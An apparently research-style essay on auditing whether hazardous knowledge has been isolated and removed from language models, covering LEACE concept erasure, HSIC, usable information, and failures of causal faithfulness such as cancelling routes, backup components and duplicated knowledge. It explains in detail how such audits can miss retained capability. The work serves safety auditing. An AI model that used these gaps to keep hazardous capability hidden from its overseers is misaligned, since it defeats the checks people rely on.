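Silencing the selected neurons had a small effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not have depended on which neurons the probe selected. MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons caused no drop. Cavus and colleagues take these results as support for a causal effect, but they didn't check whether silencing the selected neurons also damaged the models' general abilities.

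A developer who located hazardous knowledge with a sparse probe and deleted the neurons it selected would face the same uncertainty. The probe's accuracy would show that those neurons carry a signal, but other components carrying nearly the same signal would probably remain. Some of these, like R, would not contribute to the capability, while others might be able to replace the deleted neurons. Their correlations with the deleted neurons wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

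## What does zero covariance between a component and a hazardous topic guarantee?

To rule out stand-ins for deleted neurons, an auditor could require that no activation in the rest of the network covaries with the hazardous topic. A theorem from research on fairness and interpretability shows exactly what this stricter standard achieves, and it is the strongest positive result for covariance as evidence of isolation.

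### The theorem

Let $X$ be the vector of activations at one place in the network, and let $Z$ be 1 for hazardous prompts and 0 for ordinary ones. The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ lists the covariance of each activation with $Z$. A linear predictor estimates $Z$ from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. We say that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

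Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if and only if $\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Their proof goes through the average activations of each class. For each activation $X_i$,

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z) = P(Z=1)\,\big(E[X_i \mid Z=1] - E[X_i]\big),$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the average over hazardous prompts equals the average over all prompts.

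If both classes have the same average activations, a linear predictor can't beat a constant under a convex loss. The predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average activations, so it is the same for both classes. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least the loss from giving that average prediction every time.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. Then no small change to a weight reduces the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero at that guess. With two classes, the slope for the weight on $X_i$ is $-\text{Cov}(X_i, Z)$, so every covariance must be zero.

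Equal averages are easy to check, and they rule out every linear probe at once, including those that combine thousands of activations. A failed probe is weaker evidence because it might only have been trained badly. The calculation doesn't condition on anything, so it avoids the colliders and noisy summaries that can distort partial correlation. The theorem also covers topics with more than two classes, and it extends to continuous quantities if the loss is squared error.

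Zero covariance does not rule out a linear classifier with high accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose an activation is always 0 on ordinary prompts, while on hazardous prompts it is +1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is zero and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn to predict a constant. But if the classes are equally common, labeling a prompt hazardous when the activation exceeds 0.5 gives 95% accuracy.

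### Erasing a topic from the activations

Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to derive a method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), that makes the covariance zero while changing the activations as little as possible. It replaces each activation vector $x$ with

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - E[X]).$$

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average activations. $W$ then whitens the result, rescaling and mixing the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the topic, which is a single direction if there are two classes. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

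Whitening matters because activations are correlated with one another. In an example from the paper, $X_1$ and $Z$ are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Only $X_2$ covaries with $Z$. Setting $X_2$ to zero would remove the covariance, but the average squared change would be 2. LEACE instead replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, which halves the change by keeping the part of $X_2$ that is independent of $Z$.

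A common shortcut removes each activation vector's component along the direction between the average activations on hazardous and ordinary prompts. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this is a special case of LEACE in which the activations are already centered and whitened.

Language models rely heavily on information that LEACE can remove. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They had to fit the eraser one layer at a time, because erasing at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. They recommended further tests on much narrower concepts, and knowledge of a family of toxins would be one.

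### Information in the size of an activation

The theorem applies only to linear predictors. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability on ordinary prompts, and +3 or −3 with equal probability on hazardous ones. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is zero and no linear probe can do better than guessing. But the activation's absolute value identifies the class perfectly, and the next MLP could easily compute it. Zero covariance at layer 8 therefore doesn't guarantee zero covariance at layer 9.

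The last step of a language model can leak information too, even though the layer that scores the possible next words is linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a construction with two activations. In a simple version, hazardous prompts lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and ordinary ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both activations average zero in each class, so neither covaries with the class. But if four words have the scores $x_1+x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $-x_1-x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, a different word has the highest score at each point, so the model's choice of word reveals the class.

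The leak comes from picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no output can't leak this way, under a stricter definition of guardedness that also covers thresholded predictions. But a model answering a WMDP question chooses among four letters, so the proof doesn't apply.

### Leaks within subgroups

The overall covariance can also be zero when a component carries linear information. Suppose an audit has equal numbers of true and false statements about viruses and about toxins. One activation is +1 for true statements about viruses and −1 for false ones, and the signs are reversed for toxins. Its covariance with truth is zero across all the statements. Among the virus statements alone, the covariance is 0.5 and a linear probe would classify every statement correctly. The auditor can detect this leak with covariance only by splitting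 the prompts by subject.

In some cases, forcing the overall covariance to zero makes a component reveal more about whether a prompt is hazardous. Suppose half the prompts are hazardous, and 80% of these use technical language, compared with 20% of the ordinary prompts. A component's activation is 1 if the language is technical and 0 otherwise, so it covaries with hazard, averaging 0.8 on hazardous prompts and 0.2 on ordinary ones. A developer removes the difference by subtracting 0.6 whenever the prompt is hazardous. Both averages are now 0.2, and the covariance is zero. Before the correction, the activation gave no information about hazard beyond whether the language was technical. Now it identifies every hazardous prompt, because it is always 0.4 or −0.6 on hazardous prompts and 1 or 0 on ordinary ones.

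He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the conflict is general for linear information. The overall covariance is the sum of the average covariance within groups and a term for the difference between groups, which are −0.096 and +0.096 in the example. If the groups differ in how often they are hazardous and the activations still encode group membership linearly, the second term isn't zero. The first term must cancel it for the overall covariance to be zero, so at least one group has a leak.

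He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. An image network called RAD-DINO had converted each X-ray into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. They wanted the embeddings to remain useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are strongly associated, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. They fitted LEACE on one group of patients to erase information about the tube from the embeddings, trained attackers to detect the tube on a second group, and tested the attackers on a third.

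The score here is how often an attacker ranks an image with a tube above one without. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 50%, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, the better of a linear attacker and a small neural network scored 80.4%, below the 88.6% that knowing the diagnosis alone would give. But when He and colleagues compared only images with the same diagnosis, and told the attacker what it was, the attacker still scored 77.1%, down from 87.0% before erasure. A linear attacker scored 60.6%.

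Some of the linear leak came from fitting LEACE on different patients. When they fitted it on the same images they were releasing, a linear attacker still scored 56.4% and 53.0% in the two diagnosis groups. A variant that makes the covariance zero within each group lowered these scores to 50.2% and 48.3%. They also tried a published method that subtracts the average difference, as in the example with technical language. Compared with no erasure, it raised the neural network attacker's within-group score by 6.6 to 14.2 percentage points across three image networks.

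The nonlinear leak was larger on photographs of faces, where the researchers erased one attribute at a time for 85 pairs of attributes. Without knowing the second attribute, linear attackers averaged between 53.8% and 55.4% across four image networks, and neural-network attackers averaged between 86.3% and 90.3%. These figures show that a large amount of information can remain when the covariance is zero, but they don't predict how much a language model would leak after unlearning, because they come from image networks and LEACE is a light edit.

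*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that tries to limit the damage to useful information by also keeping the covariance with a chosen task exactly as it was. This can help if the model's later layers are fixed. However, Holstege and colleagues proved that an unregularized linear predictor retrained on the edited activations makes the same predictions with LEACE as with SPLINCE. He and colleagues point out that SPLINCE also can't avoid the within-group leak, because it keeps the task information that causes the conflict.

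### Information that a given predictor can use

These examples all turn on who is trying to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones, and define the usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

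$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that a predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. If the family contains every predictor, the difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the mutual information, which is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the difference is proportional to $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

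For the activation that is ±1 or ±3, linear predictors can use 0 bits, while a family that includes functions of its size can use a full bit if the classes are equally common. Squaring the activation adds no mutual information, but it lets linear predictors use the whole bit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. An encrypted message contains all the information of the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, because a network could in principle store the concept in encrypted form.

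A linear probe is at the low end of this scale, a small neural network is higher, and a whole language model fine-tuned on the activations is higher still. If each family includes all the constant guesses, a larger family never extracts less information than a smaller one, although it may need far more examples to extract it.

When the information concerns hazardous answers, the auditor has to choose a family of probes. The text of a question normally determines its correct answer, so a component that retains the full question has as much mutual information with the answer as possible, even in a model that knows no virology. A virologist who could read the activations could work out the answer. The information claim therefore refers to usable information. The family should be at least as powerful as the layers after the component, since otherwise the model might use information that the probe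 missed, but it shouldn't add any knowledge of virology.

### Kernel measures and HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to nonlinear relationships without training a predictor. Some unlearning methods and audits rely on it. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a measure of how similar two data points are, and it corresponds to a list of features $\phi(x)$, possibly infinite, whose products sum to that similarity. With a second kernel $l$ and features $\psi(y)$ for the other variable, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, define HSIC as

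$$\text{HSIC}(X,Y) = \|C_{XY}\|^2, \qquad C_{XY} = \text{Cov}\big(\phi(X), \psi(Y)\big).$$

In other words, HSIC takes the covariance of every feature of $X$ with every feature of $Y$, squares them and adds them up. The simplest kernel is linear and uses the activations themselves as the features. As *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes, HSIC then measures only the ordinary cross-covariance matrix, so a zero gives the same guarantee as the LEACE theorem. The Gaussian kernel,

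$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

has infinitely many features. With Gaussian kernels on both sides, HSIC is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

To estimate HSIC from $n$ prompts, the auditor puts the similarity of every pair of prompts into two matrices, $K$ for the activations and $L$ for the answers. The usual estimator is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH),$$

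where $H$ has $1 - 1/n$ on the diagonal and $-1/n$ elsewhere. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the average of each row and column, and the trace (tr) then adds up the products of matching entries. The result is large when prompts with similar activations also have similar answers. This estimator tends to be positive even for independent variables, so the auditor compares it with the values from randomly shuffled answers.

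The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance at which two points no longer count as similar. For the earlier activation of ±1 or ±3, with equally common classes and a second kernel that is 1 for prompts of the same class and 0 otherwise, the true HSIC is 0.117 at a bandwidth of 1, 0.032 at 3 and 0.0006 at 10. At a bandwidth of 10, all four values count as nearly the same, and the dependence would be very hard to tell from noise. A bandwidth that is far too small also fails, because each prompt then counts as similar only to itself. $K$ is close to the identity matrix, and shuffling the answers makes almost no difference to the estimate.

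A common default bandwidth is the median distance between data points, which would be 3 for those four values. Xu, Liu and Sutherland found that this worked on a simple artificial dependence with 4 dimensions but struggled when they added noise dimensions to bring the total to 10 or 15. A kernel trained to detect the dependence needed far fewer samples. In *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019) combine tests at several bandwidths to avoid choosing just one.

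Xu, Liu and Sutherland give an extreme example in which $Y$ is random except for its fifteenth decimal place, which is copied from $X$. The two are dependent, so HSIC isn't zero, but a Gaussian kernel would need an impractically large number of samples to detect it. A small HSIC limits how strongly smooth functions of the activations can covary with the answer, a property that *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) uses in its proofs. It gives much weaker protection against functions that change sharply over short distances. In terms of usable information, a Gaussian HSIC therefore covers every predictor in theory, but mostly the smooth ones in practice.

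### Recognizing the topic and knowing the answer

So far $Z$ has mostly been the topic of a prompt, which a model can detect from the wording even if it was never trained on virology data. Different tokens have different vectors, so activations would differ somewhat between topics even in a network with random weights. A remainder with no hazardous knowledge would therefore usually fail a test for zero covariance with the topic.

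A component can have zero covariance with a hazardous topic and still encode which statements about that topic are true. Suppose an activation is +1 for true statements about viruses, −1 for false ones, and 0 for all statements on ordinary subjects. If half the virus statements are true, the activation averages 0 on virus statements and 0 on ordinary ones, so its covariance with the topic is zero. A linear probe could still use it to determine whether each virus statement is true.

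Testing against the answers instead creates another problem if the topic helps to predict them. Suppose half the statements are about viruses, and 70% of those are true, compared with 30% of the others. A component that encodes only the topic then has a covariance of 0.10 with truth, and a probe that uses it is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Within either group of statements, the component doesn't help to predict which are true. In their X-ray study, He and colleagues similarly distinguish what the diagnosis already implies about the chest tube from what the embedding adds.

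The remedy is to measure the information about the answer $Y$ that the activations provide beyond the topic $T$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, T).$$

*Data Checklist* (2024) uses this kind of conditional measure to remove the contribution of chosen attributes when testing datasets, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations. For an isolation audit, $T$ could also include the length of each answer option, because some WMDP questions can be answered from length alone.

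The auditor also has to decide how to represent the answer. The correct letter in a multiple-choice question is arbitrary, and a middle layer might represent the right drug or enzyme without having matched it to a letter. The layer's covariance with the letter would then be zero even though it contains the knowledge. A better test is probably to show the model one option at a time and measure covariance with whether that option is correct, because this label means the same thing for every question.

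### Bearing on the four claims

Zero covariance with the topic does not by itself support any of the four claims. Zero covariance with the correct answer, measured within each subject, supports a limited form of the information claim. It implies that linear predictors can extract nothing useful from those activations on prompts like those tested, although this guarantee has a gap for accuracy. It also assumes that the auditor knows the true averages, which a finite set of prompts only approximates.

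The pathway claim needs more than zero covariance, because later layers are nonlinear and can recover an answer from the size of an activation or from a combination of several activations. The removal claim is about the network after the designated module is deleted, and covariances measured before deletion may not hold afterward. An auditor could measure them again, but testing the altered model on the questions would be more direct. The theorem doesn't establish the durability claim either, because it applies to the activations that the current parameters produce, and fine-tuning changes those parameters. In the example with ±1 and ±3, fine-tuning would only have to train a later layer to respond to the activation's size.

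## When can components look independent although a pathway exists?

Suppose an auditor had a test that could detect any dependence between two quantities, however nonlinear. Even if the test showed that a component in the remainder is independent of the correct answers to hazardous questions, the component might still help produce those answers. Ruling this out requires assuming faithfulness.

A probability distribution is faithful to a causal graph if it has no independences, marginal or conditional, beyond those that d-separation in the graph predicts. The Markov condition alone never justifies removing an arrow, because a graph that joins every pair of variables predicts no independences and so satisfies the condition for any data. Therefore, when a component and the answer are independent, only the faithfulness assumption rules out a graph in which the component affects the answer.

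*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists ways that two directly connected variables can still be independent: paths that cancel, exclusive-or relationships, and variables that determine one another exactly. Experiments on language models suggest that this can also happen when one component acts only if another fails.

### Routes that cancel

In the earlier example, H was how far a prompt calls for hazardous knowledge, C the activation of the designated module, R the activation of a bystander in the remainder, and Y how strongly the model favors the correct answer. Now let R contribute to the answer, and add a component S that nearly copies R and pushes the answer the other way:

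$$S = R + e_S, \qquad Y = C + 0.5R - 0.5S + e_Y,$$

where $e_S$ has variance 0.01 and $e_Y$ has variance 1. Once C is known, R has a remaining variance of $1 - 0.64^2 = 0.5904$, and its covariance with S is the same. So

$$\text{Cov}(R,Y \mid C) = 0.5 \times 0.5904 - 0.5 \times 0.5904 = 0.$$

R gave this same result when it was a true bystander. But deleting S changes the covariance to $0.5 \times 0.5904 \approx 0.30$.

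Deleting the designated module, C, doesn't expose the second route either. The answer Y then has no relation to H, so the removal claim holds. But deleting S as well, without adding anything to the network, raises the correlation between H and Y to 0.36, more than half of the original model's 0.57.

An auditor who suspected S could condition on it along with C. The partial correlation of R and Y would then be about 0.05, so the route is detectable in principle. The correlation is small because S nearly copies R, so R has a variance of only about 0.01 once S is known. With the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a standard test would miss a correlation of this size more often than not.

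Researchers have found this kind of opposition in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls it erasure and reports that late MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, often lower the score of the word the model favors. When the researchers ablated attention layers that promote that word, the MLP layers lowered its score by less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case in which an early component adds $x$ to a word's score and a later component responds by adding $-0.7x$. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the score changes by only $0.3x$. If the later component added $-x$, the score wouldn't change at all.

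Opposition also occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the vectors from adjacent layers tended to point in opposing directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite, and some pairs reached −0.4. Independent random vectors of the same dimension would almost never go below −0.1. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared about a fifth of the way through, so the model learns it.

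To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's contribution, and the opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. In the fifty directions where a layer had written most strongly, the next layer's responses clustered around +0.5, which reinforces what the earlier layer wrote, and −1, which cancels it entirely.

These results show that nearly exact cancellation is normal in many transformers, though GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern. They don't show that two complete routes to an answer cancel, since the reversed content could be anything. Cancellation hides that content's effect on the output, but the content is present in the residual stream between the two layers, where an auditor could still measure its dependence on the answer.

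### Answers that no single component carries

Let A and B be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the answer be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only A or only B still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Each bit is independent of the answer, so even HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would correctly be zero for each, although the two bits together determine the answer. The PC algorithm would delete both edges to the answer in its first round.

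The obvious remedy is to test A and B together. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can hold between whole groups even when it fails among the individual numbers inside a group, for example because of an exclusive-or. An auditor should therefore test a layer's activations as one vector, with a measure that detects nonlinear dependence, before testing neurons separately.

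Testing components in groups doesn't help if the two bits that together determine the answer are in different groups. Testing every combination takes many tests, because the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B make 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Larger codes are even harder to detect. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of ten random bits are 1, any nine of them are independent of it. Testing the whole remainder as a single vector would avoid the search, but that vector contains the question, which by itself determines the answer.

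Exact independence requires the bits to be balanced, and auditors often balance their test sets on purpose. In the earlier example, an activation marked true statements about viruses and toxins with opposite signs. It was independent of truth only because each subject had equally many statements. If 60% of the statements were about viruses, the activation's correlation with truth would be 0.2, which a few hundred statements would usually reveal. Auditors can therefore easily check for joint codes like this by repeating a test with a different mix of subjects, although they have to guess which feature of the prompts to vary.

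### Components that act as backups

McGrath and colleagues also describe a toy model of a backup. One component outputs $x$, which normally equals its input $u$, and the answer is $x + f$, where

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

While the first component works, the backup outputs 0 on every prompt. A constant is independent of everything, whether or not the auditor conditions on other variables, so no dependence test could detect the backup. If somebody sets $x$ to zero, the backup outputs $u$ and the answer stays the same.

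*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods other than dependence tests can also miss a backup component. In the intact model, a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same derivative of the output, and the same effect when ablated alone. Any score calculated for each component from these quantities must then rate the two equally, and distinguishing them requires removing the main component.

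The best-known real example is in GPT-2 Small, among the attention heads that identify who receives something in a sentence. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name to the output. Gong and colleagues report that the right name outscores the wrong one by 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

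McGrath and colleagues showed in 2023 that compensation also occurs in a different model and task. They gave Chinchilla 7B 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the model's preferred word. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, which they called the Hydra effect. Other attention layers contributed more, and MLP layers erased less. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship between loss and compensation was tightest, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier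 researchers had suspected as the cause.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They found compensation in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the compensation came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model scores possible next words. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. A few neurons accounted for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the helpful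 neurons differed between prompts, and none was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda thought that no single mechanism was likely to explain all this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one does, and that the compensating components were never dormant. They studied true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They adjusted the signal from those neurons gradually, from its normal strength to zero and on to the value it would have for the opposite verdict, instead of deleting the neurons. If a backup switched on when the signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump, whereas the contribution of a component that always opposes the signal would change in a straight line.

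The effects mostly varied linearly with the signal's strength. Of 81 directions in later layers that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. One Gemma neuron went from lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the signal weakened and reversed. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small fitted the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

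The dispute matters for auditing. If much of what researchers have called backup is a form of cancellation, the components involved always oppose the main signal, so they are active in the intact model and a dependence test has something to detect. Rushing and Nanda also observed that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do the main heads' job on other kinds of text, which suggests that some components look dormant only because the test prompts are too narrow. But evidence in the intact model may be weak. When Gong and colleagues used the best available scores from the intact GPT-2 Small to find the eight known backup heads, a backup head ranked above a non-backup head 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the three main heads were ablated raised this to 94%. Ablating other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave only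 about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were ablated.

For a removable module, a complete backup is less dangerous than cancellation. Deleting the module would activate the backup, and the model would still answer the hazardous questions, so a tester would see that the removal had failed. Backups are more of a problem when someone ablates components in the remainder one at a time, because each may seem unimportant if another compensates for its loss. The experiments concern simple tasks, such as recalling a fact or copying a name, in fairly small models. It is unknown whether models compensate as readily for lost knowledge of virology.

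### Duplicated knowledge

Two components can also hold the same fact while both are active. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They first found the neurons that contribute most to a fact, such as that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. They call a group of these neurons degenerate if suppressing any part of the group lowers the probability of the correct answer by no more than a small threshold, while suppressing the whole group lowers it by more than a larger one. The term comes from biology, where different structures can perform the same function. Each neuron may also help to store other facts, so the neurons aren't simply spare copies.

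Chen and colleagues found degenerate neurons in four models, including GPT-2 and BERT. They searched only for pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with each added neuron. Their results can't show how often three or more neurons share a fact.

Partial dependence fails to detect duplicates. Suppose the designated module C has an exact duplicate D in the rest of the network, and either can produce the answer alone. Both have a strong marginal dependence on the answer. But once the auditor conditions on C, D has no variation left, so its partial covariance with the answer is zero. The auditor would conclude that D merely reflects C, although D could produce the answer without it. Close substitutes may be common, as they were for the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues studied.

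### Activations determined by the prompt

The problem with duplicates is one case of a more general problem. The prompt determines every activation, so if the auditor conditions on the whole prompt, each component is constant and therefore independent of the answer, regardless of how much knowledge of virology the model contains.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains how the PC algorithm can fail when one variable determines another. Suppose a prompt X determines an activation M, and M affects the answer Y. Given X, M is constant, so M and Y are independent and the algorithm deletes the edge between them. Given M, X and Y are independent because X affects Y only through M, so the algorithm deletes that edge too. In the resulting graph, neither X nor M affects Y.

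Statisticians have tried to adapt structure learning to cases where some variables determine others. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), Scheines and colleagues removed every variable that the others determine and recovered the graph of the rest. Luo added rules for detecting deterministic relationships, and Mabrouk and colleagues detected them by measuring how uncertain one variable remains once others are known. Lemeire and colleagues generalized the idea to "information equivalence", which holds when two variables are equally informative about a third. The paper notes that all these methods can only narrow the answer to a class of graphs, and that none allows for hidden common causes.

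In a language model, the first approach would remove every activation. An auditor who detected determinism would learn only what the architecture already implies. Information equivalence describes the duplicate D, but at best it would show that the data are insufficient to determine whether the answer depends on C, D or both.

In practice, auditors condition on much less than the whole prompt, and the remaining variation comes from differences between prompts. Faithfulness is therefore a property of a network together with a set of prompts, and testing the same network on different prompts may give a different result. The result also depends on how much the auditor conditions on. In the version of the example with a real second route, $Y = C + 0.217R + e_Y$, the partial correlation of R and Y given C is 0.16. If R is an earlier component's activation plus independent variation with variance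 0.01, and the auditor also conditions on that earlier component, the partial correlation falls to 0.02, although the route is as strong as before.

As the example with a noisy C showed, conditioning on too little makes bystanders look like second routes. Conditioning on too much has the opposite effect and hides real second routes. The auditor has to choose how much to condition on, and the data don't determine the right amount.

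### How common near-violations are

The standard defense of faithfulness is that exact violations have probability zero when the strengths of the routes are drawn at random from a continuous range. In the cancellation example, the strengths of the two routes would have to match exactly. In general, the strengths that produce a misleading independence form a surface with zero volume in the space of all possible strengths.

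Uhler and colleagues accept this but reply that data from a finite sample can't distinguish an exact violation from a near one. They use a stricter condition, which Zhang and Spirtes had introduced in 2003. For a threshold $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a Gaussian distribution is $\lambda$-strong-faithful if, for every pair of variables $i$ and $j$ and every set $T$ of other variables,

$$T \text{ d-separates } i \text{ and } j \iff |\rho_{ij\cdot T}| \le \lambda.$$

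So every partial correlation that the graph allows to be nonzero must be larger than $\lambda$. With $n$ observations and a fixed number of variables, reliability guarantees for the PC algorithm use a $\lambda$ of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 1,273 biology questions, $\lambda$ is about 0.03.

Near-violations of faithfulness do have volume in the parameter space, and it can be very large. Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with ten variables, connected each variable to two others on average, and drew the strength of each connection uniformly between −1 and 1. Strong faithfulness failed in nearly all cases for $\lambda = 0.1$, in about 90% for 0.01, and in about 70% for 0.001. It failed more often in denser graphs.

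They also proved lower bounds for particular kinds of graph. For ten variables, their formulas give:

| Graph | Minimum share that fails, λ = 0.1 | Minimum share that fails, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (no loops) | 61% | 9% |
| Single loop | 99% | 37% |
| One source, eight parallel routes, one target | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last graph most resembles a transformer, where a question can affect the answer through many components in parallel. Near-violations are common in this graph because each additional route adds more ways for effects to cancel. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak connections, with cutoffs as high as 0.75, near-violations became much rarer in trees but hardly less common in graphs with many parallel routes.

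*Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (Lin, Uhler and colleagues, 2012) showed that the shape of the surfaces matters as well as their number. Near-violations occupy the most volume where a surface crosses itself. For example, one strength drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 falls within 0.01 of zero 1% of the time. The product of two such strengths does so 5.6% of the time, because either can be small. A signal passing through several components in a row is proportional to such a product. Lin and colleagues found that long chains violate strong faithfulness more often than graphs in which one variable affects all the others directly.

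These figures are not the probability that an audit of a language model will go wrong. They cover all pairs of variables and all conditioning sets, whereas an auditor may need only a few. They also assume linear effects with uniformly random strengths, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Lin and colleagues point out that the volume changes with the assumed distribution.

Knowing the order of the layers also helps, because the auditor can then test each connection directly. In the example with S, this means testing whether R and Y are independent given H, C and S. Their partial correlation is no longer exactly zero, but it is only about 0.05, so detecting it requires a large enough sample. Testing conditional independence has other statistical difficulties as well.

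### Systems that are regulated to look independent

The argument from rarity also assumes that nothing pushes the pathways' strengths toward a balance. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (Andersen, 2013) compares violations to rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly irrational, but people encounter rational numbers all the time because they don't pick their numbers at random.

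Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. Salt outside the slug affects the salt inside it in several ways, but two ion pumps in its cells together hold the internal balance steady. Over the normal range of conditions, internal and external salinity are therefore statistically independent despite being causally connected. Slugs whose mechanisms were poorly balanced tended to die, so evolution favored the values that violate faithfulness. Andersen adds that an imperfect balance can also mislead, because if the mismatch is smaller than the measurement error, the data look the same as they would under an exact violation.

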